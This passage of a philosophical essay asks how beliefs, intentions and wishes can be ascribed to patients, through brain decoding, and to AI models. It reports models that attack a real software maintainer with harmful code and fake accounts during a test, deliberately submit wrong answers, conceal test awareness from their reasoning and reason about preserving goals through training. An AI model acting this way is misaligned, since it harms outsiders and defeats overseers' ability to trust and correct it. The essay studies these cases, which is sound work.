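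Even 71 per cent accuracy is weak evidence of what one person intends on one occasion. Repeating the measurement could help. If a patient gave the same answer three times and each recording had an independent 71 per cent chance of being right, the majority result would be right about 80 per cent of the time. Someone who is imagining tennis to mean "yes" can do it again when asked, but someone who has just decided to press a button can't repeat that same decision for another recording.

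Training the decoder also depended on people's outward behaviour. Haynes and colleagues knew which recordings to label "adding" because the participants later picked an answer. Haynes warned that the method could not become a general mind-reading device, because researchers must first observe someone thinking each kind of thought.

### Words that people say silently

Electrodes inside the brain can pick up much more detail. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people who had lost most or all of their ability to speak, three from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and one from a stroke. All had tiny electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement, as part of a trial of devices that turn attempted speech into text. Trying to speak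 is tiring for people with paralysis, so the researchers wanted to know whether the devices could use inner speech instead.

Three participants silently said whole sentences that they had seen on a screen, and a decoder produced text as they went along, though with many errors. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates were 14, 24 and 33 per cent of words. Two of the participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26 and 54 per cent.

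Each word produced a similar pattern whether a participant tried to say it aloud or said it silently, though the pattern was weaker in silent speech. This fits Ryle's idea that silent talk is speech we withhold, and Sellars's idea that to think something silently is to be on the point of saying it. It doesn't support Ryle's suggestion that such talk consists of non-sayings, since something plainly occurs. The recordings also differed between trying to speak and speaking silently, whatever the word. This difference appeared even in a man who could move only his eyes. He was doing different things when he tried to say a word and when he said it silently, though he looked the same to anyone watching.

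Silent speech has other marks of a mental action. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* (2023) found that the brain prepares for a silent speech sound much as it does for a movement. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, asked eight people in a scanner to repeat syllables silently, either softly or loudly. The louder the silent speech seemed to them, the more active their speech areas were. People can therefore control how they say something silently as well as what they say.

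But words also come to mind unprompted, and users of these devices may not want them to appear on a screen. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. For devices that rely on attempted speech, they trained the decoder to treat silent speech as silence. This worked on recordings, though they had not yet tried it in live use. For devices that rely on silent speech, they had one participant silently say a keyword to unlock the decoder. The system was right 98.75 per cent of the time about whether she had said it. The keyword protects her privacy only because she can choose whether to say it. It should also be a phrase that seldom comes to mind by itself.

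### Words or thoughts?

Kunz and colleagues also looked for silent speech they had not requested. A woman saw three arrows, remembered them, and then moved a joystick in the same directions. The researchers could tell something about each arrow from activity in her speech area, probably because she was silently repeating words such as "up, right, up". When she instead had to remember a drawing of three connected lines, which called for the same kind of hand movements, they could tell nothing about the directions from that activity.

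The researchers then told her to remember the arrows either in words or as a picture. She remembered them perfectly both ways, but the signal was clearly stronger when she used words. The decoder was mainly detecting the words she used to help herself remember. If it had been detecting her memory of the arrows, the signal should have differed less between the two methods.

In another test, two participants counted shapes of a certain colour in a grid. The decoder's numbers tended to rise during the count, as they would if the participants were counting silently. Freer thinking was much harder to decode. When the researchers asked participants to think of a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. The researchers could not recover complete, intelligible sentences from anyone's free thought.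 Better electrodes might make this possible for people who think in sentences, but many thoughts may never take that form, and this kind of decoder cannot detect thoughts without words.

A decoded word may not be one the person said silently, because hearing or reading a word produced similar patterns. For one participant, the researchers identified words more accurately when she listened to them than when she tried to say them. In ordinary use, a researcher would usually know whether someone nearby was talking, but not whether the participant was remembering a remark she had heard.

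The attitude is harder to detect than the words. Suppose the woman on the bench had worn such electrodes and silently said "I left it unlocked". A researcher might have recovered most of the sentence, but she could have said the same words while judging that she had left the door unlocked, wondering whether she had, or imagining how she would confess to her husband that evening. If she had silently said "I wish I'd locked it", the researcher would have had better evidence of a wish, because people seldom say this to themselves unless they mean it. But her friend would have had the same kind of evidence from hearing her say it on the phone.

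## Ascribing beliefs, intentions and wishes to AI systems

The patients in the scanner gave no outward sign of thinking, but their brains were like those of people who can report their thoughts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by contrast, produce more text than anyone could read, and researchers can record everything that happens inside them. But there is no similar machine whose beliefs and wishes we already know, so researchers have nothing to check the recordings against.

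A language model produces text in small pieces, each about as long as a short word. Each piece depends on the text so far, called the *context*, and on billions of numbers set during training. People who disagree about whether a model has beliefs, intentions or wishes can all say that it "wrote" or "answered" something, if they mean only that it produced the text.

### What a model offers an ascriber

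The most obvious evidence for ascribing mental states to a model is its answers. A model asked for the capital of Australia will answer "Canberra" in thousands of separate conversations. This suggests something like a standing belief, since the model's weights are the same in all of them. A single answer is poor evidence of an act of judging, because it doesn't show that the model settled a question that had been open.

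Many models also write *reasoning text*, or a "chain of thought", before they answer, and this is a better place to look for judging. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, quote an example from tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was working in a simulated computer network and questioned whether the software site GitHub, as it appeared there, was real. It argued that the site had a genuine security certificate, which an imitation could not have, and concluded that the site was real. Elsewhere in the tests, it concluded just as emphatically that the site was a fabrication. If a person had muttered either train of thought, we would say that she had made a judgment.

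How a model behaves over a long task is better evidence that it intends something. Engineers can connect a model to tools that let it run programs and send messages for hours. If it tries one way after another to reach the same result and stops once it succeeds, it behaves like someone who intends to reach that result.

The last kind of evidence is internal. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. These change from moment to moment, so they might be evidence of an occurrent state, such as a judgment. A standing state, such as a belief, would have to lie in the model's weights, which stay fixed, or in the context. If the context contains the sentence "The customer is a vegetarian", a model may plan a week of meals around it, but if someone deletes the sentence, the model may suggest beef. People don't usually lose beliefs this way, though a forgetful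 person who relies on a notebook comes close.

### Reading a model as a rational agent

Interpretationists base ascription on conduct as a whole, so they need not examine a system's internal workings. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) uses models' ability to introduce new names to challenge the view that a model is like a library, whose books have meaning only because their authors meant something. Suppose a model finds a fault in a program, calls it "the midnight bug", and uses this name correctly from then on. The name can't have got its reference from an earlier author, because nobody had named the fault before. The easiest explanation is that the model intends to refer to the fault and has certain beliefs about it. For an interpretationist, the success of this explanation is direct evidence that the model has these attitudes.

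A critic may reply that the explanation is easy only because we don't know the details of how the model works. The paper answers that the same is true of people. Someone might one day explain all our behaviour by our neurons, but beliefs and intentions would still be useful for explaining it. This is a fair answer, though the example only supports ascribing a few beliefs about a bug to the model, and doesn't show what the model wants in general.

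*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies interpretationism to *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a routine for planning. In an experiment by Park and colleagues (2023), such agents lived in a simulated town. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went on to plan one. *AI Wellbeing* holds that interpretationists and dispositionalists should agree about this agent, because both care about how it is disposed to act.

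The experimenters wrote the goal into the description, but this does not rule out an intention to hold the party. People also get many of their aims from others, and an employee who organises a party because her manager told her to still intends to organise it. If anything intends to hold the party, it is the agent, which consists of the language model together with its description and memory, rather than the model alone, since the same model could drive every agent in the town, including those with no interest in parties.

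In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) required both internal representations and stable dispositions to act, not just interpretable behavior. They thought that models met the main philosophical conditions for representation, but found the evidence about action inconclusive. That evidence is now better, because models have since learned to carry out much longer tasks.

### Looking for beliefs inside

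If belief requires the right sort of internal representation, we need standards for what counts as the right sort. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four in 2024. The first is accuracy, meaning that the representation should mostly track the truth on matters the model could be expected to know about. The second is coherence, so a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false. The third is uniformity, so the model should represent truth in the same way in geography as in chemistry. The fourth is use, meaning that the representation should affect what the model does.

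Researchers often test for such representations with a *linear probe*. They run many true and false sentences through a model, record the activations, and look for a direction in which the two groups differ. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls this the simplest method and says more ambitious ones disappointed researchers. For example, a pattern that seemed to stand for God also appeared in response to vaguely awe-inspiring text, and even to text unrelated to religion.

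The standard of use is the most important, because a model could represent something it never relies on. A probe might find a difference between true and false sentences only because people write them in slightly different styles. To rule this out, researchers can alter the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

David Chalmers set a more ambitious goal in 2025, a "thought log" that would record a system's propositional attitudes over time. An entry might show that the system now has a certain goal, or thinks a certain claim is probably true. A complete log would be endless if it included every standing belief, such as that a red book cover isn't green. A log of judgments, decisions and other occurrent states is easier to imagine.

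Such a log would have to record attitudes as well as contents, and current methods are better at detecting contents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a preliminary result called the "J++ lens", which picks out concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. If it picked out "rain" and "tomorrow", the model might be predicting rain, doubting that it will rain or wondering whether it will. The electrodes that decoded silent speech didn't identify the attitude either, but the problem is worse with a model because we can't ask it which attitude it had and simply trust the reply.

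### Role play and make-believe

Sceptics can accept that models behave as if they had attitudes and still deny that they have any. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) observes that a model does not start with any particular set of beliefs, because it has learned from documents by many people who disagreed with one another. The context narrows down who might be writing, and the model continues as that author would, so on this account the beliefs belong to a hypothetical author. For example, if a text begins like a pamphlet by someone who thinks the earth is flat, the model may go on defending that view.

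Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed the idea in 2023 by comparing a chatbot to an actor who improvises. In one of their examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it, such as whether it is bigger than a mouse. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object. If we rerun this last step several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, and each will fit all the earlier answers. The chatbot had apparently never decided on an object, although it said it had.

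This is an avowal without the act it reports, though that depends on how the system works. A model that writes reasoning text before answering could write "hedgehog" there and stick to it, in which case it would have chosen an object.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that chatbot output is literally meaningless, but that we treat it as meaningful in a kind of make-believe. We can still learn from it, much as we can learn the way to a station from a map without thinking the map is telling us anything.

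The comparison with acting is most convincing when the model only talks. An actor who plays a burglar doesn't really steal anything. If he did steal from the audience, we would hold him responsible, not his character, and ask what he intended. When a model sends real messages or changes real files, a sceptic can still say that it is only playing a part, but the part then guides what the model does just as an intention would, so it is hard to say how playing the part differs from having the intention.

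### Geach's warning about machines

In *Mental Acts*, Geach gave a different reason for caution. He held that we can apply concepts such as seeing, hearing, fear and pain only as part of a web of concepts that includes those of physical objects and behaviour. To say that a dog is afraid, for example, is to connect its trembling with the thunder it hears and the bed it hides under. Geach denied that this was behaviourism, but he concluded that if we apply these concepts to anything other than living organisms, such as disembodied spirits or machines, "we do not know what we are doing".

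More evidence about an AI system wouldn't settle what we could mean by ascribing a mental state to it. Suppose a chatbot writes that it is afraid of being switched off. It has no heart that could race and it cannot hide, so most of what we connect with the word "fear" is missing. Even if researchers found a distinctive pattern of activations whenever it wrote this, they would still have to explain why that pattern should be called fear.

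Geach's warning applied only to what he called sensuous experiences. He thought that we understand judging by analogy with saying, and that people exercise concepts in judging and express them in the intelligent use of words, so he saw no grounds for ascribing concepts, in his sense, to animals. Language models lack what makes it natural to say that a dog is afraid, but unlike dogs they at least appear to use words intelligently. Geach's warning gives no reason to say that models can't judge, but it doesn't follow that he would have said they do. He might have asked whether their use of words is really intelligent.

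### Thinking aloud, or a report?

Sellars describes a child who at first thinks only out loud. What the child says at that stage is its thinking, not a report on it, and only a report can misdescribe the thinking or be insincere about it. If a model's reasoning text is thinking aloud in this sense, we can watch the model judge, but if the text is a report, we have to ask whether it is accurate.

One reason to call a model's written reasoning thinking aloud is that it helps produce the answer, which a report written only for readers would not do. The model generates each new piece of text from the pieces before it, including the reasoning. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes experiments in which OpenAI and Apollo Research altered this reasoning while testing how often models acted covertly against instructions. Covert actions became more frequent when they removed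 passages in which a model suspected a test, and rarer when they added such passages.

But a model's reasoning text can leave out what influenced its answer. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, this showed that the hint had influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning text in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but newer ones may need to write down even less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

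A model's reasoning text can also conflict with what the model does next. The Decoder mentions a model that listed all ten correct answers to a test question in its reasoning text, then submitted only five answers and deliberately made two of them wrong. Sometimes the text is hard to interpret. OpenAI found that after a certain kind of training, a model's reasoning text contained so much elaborate speculation about how others would score its behaviour that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

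The same text can contain both thinking aloud and reports about what the writer is doing. When a model multiplies two large numbers step by step, the steps are part of the calculation, so changing a digit will probably change the result. A sentence such as "I am choosing B because the evidence supports it" is a report about what the model is doing, and it can be false. People also mix the two. A woman who mutters her way through a restaurant bill is calculating aloud, but if she adds that she is only checking it out of habit, she may be wrong about that.

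Reasoning text is better evidence of what a model considered than of what it didn't. If the text contains a question, evidence bearing on it, and an answer that the later steps depend on, it is about as good evidence of judging as anyone's words could be. But if a hint doesn't appear in the text, we can't conclude that it played no part.

### Reports that researchers can check

In work that Anthropic published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey tested models' reports about their own internal states. He recorded the activations associated with a concept, added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Because he had injected the concept himself, he knew the right answer. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It almost never claimed to notice an injected thought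 when there was none.

A success rate of one in five would be very poor for a person asked what she was thinking about. But the successes are hard to explain as imitation of human talk, since nothing in the conversation revealed the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something like intention. He inserted a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", into the model's response as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often answered that it had meant the word, and made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, as a person's answer should. But the claim to have meant the word was false, since the model had not chosen it. People are seldom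 wrong about whether they said something on purpose, even when they are wrong about why they said it.

Later methods don't rely on the model's statements about itself in conversation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns a list of activations into an English description, and the other is trained to rebuild the list from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original list.

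The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him, and never suggested in its reasoning text that the situation might be a test. But according to The Decoder, the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the researchers found signs in more than 5 per cent of cases that the model recognised a test. In most of the 16, it hardly ever mentioned a test in its reasoning text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe these as cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being tested.

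This resembles Putnam's story of the decoded brain waves, but his code was too simple to produce coherent complaints about agony on its own. The translator here writes fluently enough to produce a coherent sentence from almost anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "the weather is fine" means something unrelated to the weather. The descriptions therefore need to be confirmed by independent methods, as the researchers did for their main cases.

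Even a faithful description may not justify the word "believed". Someone reading a detective novel thinks about a murder without believing that anyone has died. The activations show that Claude represented the possibility of a test, but Claude might have been wondering whether it was being tested, or treating a test as one possibility among several. The case for belief would be stronger if altering that representation changed the model's behavior.

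Lindsey's December 2026 update explains why Anthropic's interpretability team is now putting more effort into tools that turn a model's activations into text. The team had long aimed to understand every mechanism in a model, but this proved very difficult. Turning activations into text is going well enough for Anthropic to base some of its working monitors on it, though the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In this respect they are like brain recordings of unresponsive patients, which can reveal something that nobody at the bedside had noticed but can't be relied on to do so.

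### Saying that an attack would harm someone, and attacking

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model turned to a real software project outside the test. It submitted harmful code and created false accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the model's reasoning text had earlier described causing real-world harm as "completely off the table". Later reasoning text described the consequences as real, and the model continued.

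Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the incident in simulation. In a long task, a model periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary, so the researchers could change the evidence available to it by editing the summary. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs they let the model continue for up to 50 steps, and in others they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

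After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even after all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest excuse for the model, that it attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated. If that belief had driven the attacks, evidence against it should have made them less frequent. The explicit instruction did reduce attacks sharply, to 12 per cent of runs. So the model's conduct depended more on what it had been told to do than on whether anyone would get hurt.

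Six of the seven models compared often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. An ascription that depends so much on the wording of a question is not very secure.

An interpretationist would say that Mythos 5 intended to get the code into the project, since it tried several ways of doing so and the behaviour was repeatable. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic reran the task from a certain point, the model started the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. It is less clear what the model believed about the maintainer. Perhaps it believed that the maintainer was real, but it cared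 more about finishing its task. Or perhaps it had no settled belief, like the woman who sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as others but rejects the applicants who have them.

The second answer seems better, because attending to the maintainer apparently changed what the model said but not what it did. Across the models, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may not have considered harm until the researchers asked about it. Similarly, a driver may know that her tank is nearly empty, and say so if asked, yet pass every petrol station because she isn't thinking about it. But this comparison doesn't excuse the model in the runs where it wrote about harm and attacked anyway.

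A dispositionalist would reach much the same verdict, because the model had only some of the dispositions that make up the belief that the maintainer was real. It was disposed to say so, but not to act accordingly.

Someone who holds that belief requires a certain kind of representation would want to examine the model's internal workings. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on what models wrote, and acknowledged that there was no clear way to verify it. A probe might show that the model represented the maintainer as a real person throughout the attack, or only once someone asked. The second possibility should be taken seriously because of results from a larger set of simulated tests. Mythos 5 suggested in 2 per cent of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaved as intended. When the researchers asked afterwards what the test was for, it gave this answer 45 per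 cent of the time. It may have suspected this all along without writing it down, but the question may also have led it to a new judgment, as questions often do with people.

On a role-play account, the model's behaviour is not contradictory. It continued each text in the part that fit, as a conscientious adviser when asked about harm and as a determined hacker in a hacking contest. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the model's training in good behaviour may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. But the role-play account doesn't eliminate the intention, because we still have to explain why the hacker kept trying.

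Järviniemi and colleagues also concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument that it and other models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave more such arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

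The pattern is like that of Dorsch's elderly man, who can't judge at will that his risk of cancer is low but can avoid the evidence. The bias is well supported, but it is less certain that it shows a motive. Järviniemi and colleagues thought the motive was probably to complete the task, but they lacked the details of the model's training that would settle this. If training had rewarded finished tasks, it might have favoured whatever reasoning led to finishing them, whether or not the model wanted to finish them, just as natural selection favours a moth's camouflage without the moth wanting to hide.

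### Same conduct, different intentions

The larger tests also show why conduct isn't enough to ascribe intentions. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside its task. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 in none.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 therefore look equally innocent. But when they didn't attack, Opus 5.5's reasoning text was mainly about an attack being harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's was mainly about practical obstacles. Judging by the text, GPT-5.5 might have attacked if it had been easier. Geach's complaint against Ryle applies to these models too, since they must already differ in some way if they would act differently without the obstacles. Opus 5.5 also suspected more readily that its alignment was being tested,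 so it might not behave as well when it doesn't suspect a test.

An apparent aim can also appear in a model's reasoning text without anyone asking about it. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasons about how its actions during training will shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

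If the reasoning text is thinking aloud, it is decent evidence that in those episodes the model worked out what to do partly by considering its effect on its successors. It is much weaker evidence that GLM-5.3 has a standing intention to preserve certain goals. An intention need not be in mind all the time, so its absence from most of the text doesn't rule it out. But we would expect such an intention to affect what the model does across different kinds of training, including when acting on it has drawbacks. The model may be imitating the many things people have written about AI systems that protect their goals, but if it chose its actions on the basis of that idea, the source wouldn't matter much, since many people get their ambitions from novels too.

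### Why wishes are harder than beliefs

Beliefs about plain matters of fact and intentions within a task are the best-supported ascriptions. A model that answers "Canberra" in every conversation, plans trips accordingly and corrects people who say "Sydney" meets most of what Ryle would have required for belief, apart from feelings such as surprise. A model that returns to the same goal after each failure passes Anscombe's test for wanting, since it tries to get something. Ascribing judgments is nearly as well supported when the reasoning text settles a question and the later steps depend on the answer. There is less support for ascribing long-term aims, like the one GLM-5.3 seemed to have. There is least support for ascribing fear and pain, where Geach's doubt about what we would even mean by the ascription remains.

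Wishes, like fears, are harder to ascribe to AI systems than beliefs are, though for a different reason. Nobody tries to fulfil an idle wish, so behaviour gives little evidence of one. In Park's simulated town, only five of the twelve agents invited to a party came. Four of the others said they were interested but had made no plan to go. We could say that they only wished to go, but we could equally say that they were being polite, or that their words meant nothing.

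To learn what a person wishes, we would rely on an avowal. But a model learns from countless sentences in which people say what they wish, so it would probably write such sentences whether or not it wished anything. The same is true of sentences about what people believe. For beliefs, however, researchers can sort sentences into true and false without asking the model, train a probe on them, and check whether the model uses what the probe detects. They have no comparable list of things the model wishes. A probe trained on the model's avowals might only detect that it was about to write "I wish".

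The dispositionalist's answer about the Weather Watchers, that one who wants rain is disposed to be pleased when it rains, doesn't help much with AI models either. We would first have to know what it is for a model to be pleased, and pleasure seems to belong with the concepts that Geach warned about. Someone who wishes that something were so must believe that it isn't, and researchers could look for that belief. If a model wrote that it wished a user had stayed longer while representing the user as still present, we would have a reason to dismiss the wish. Representing the user as gone would remove that objection but wouldn't show that the model had the wish, since a model that merely reported the user's departure would represent the same thing.
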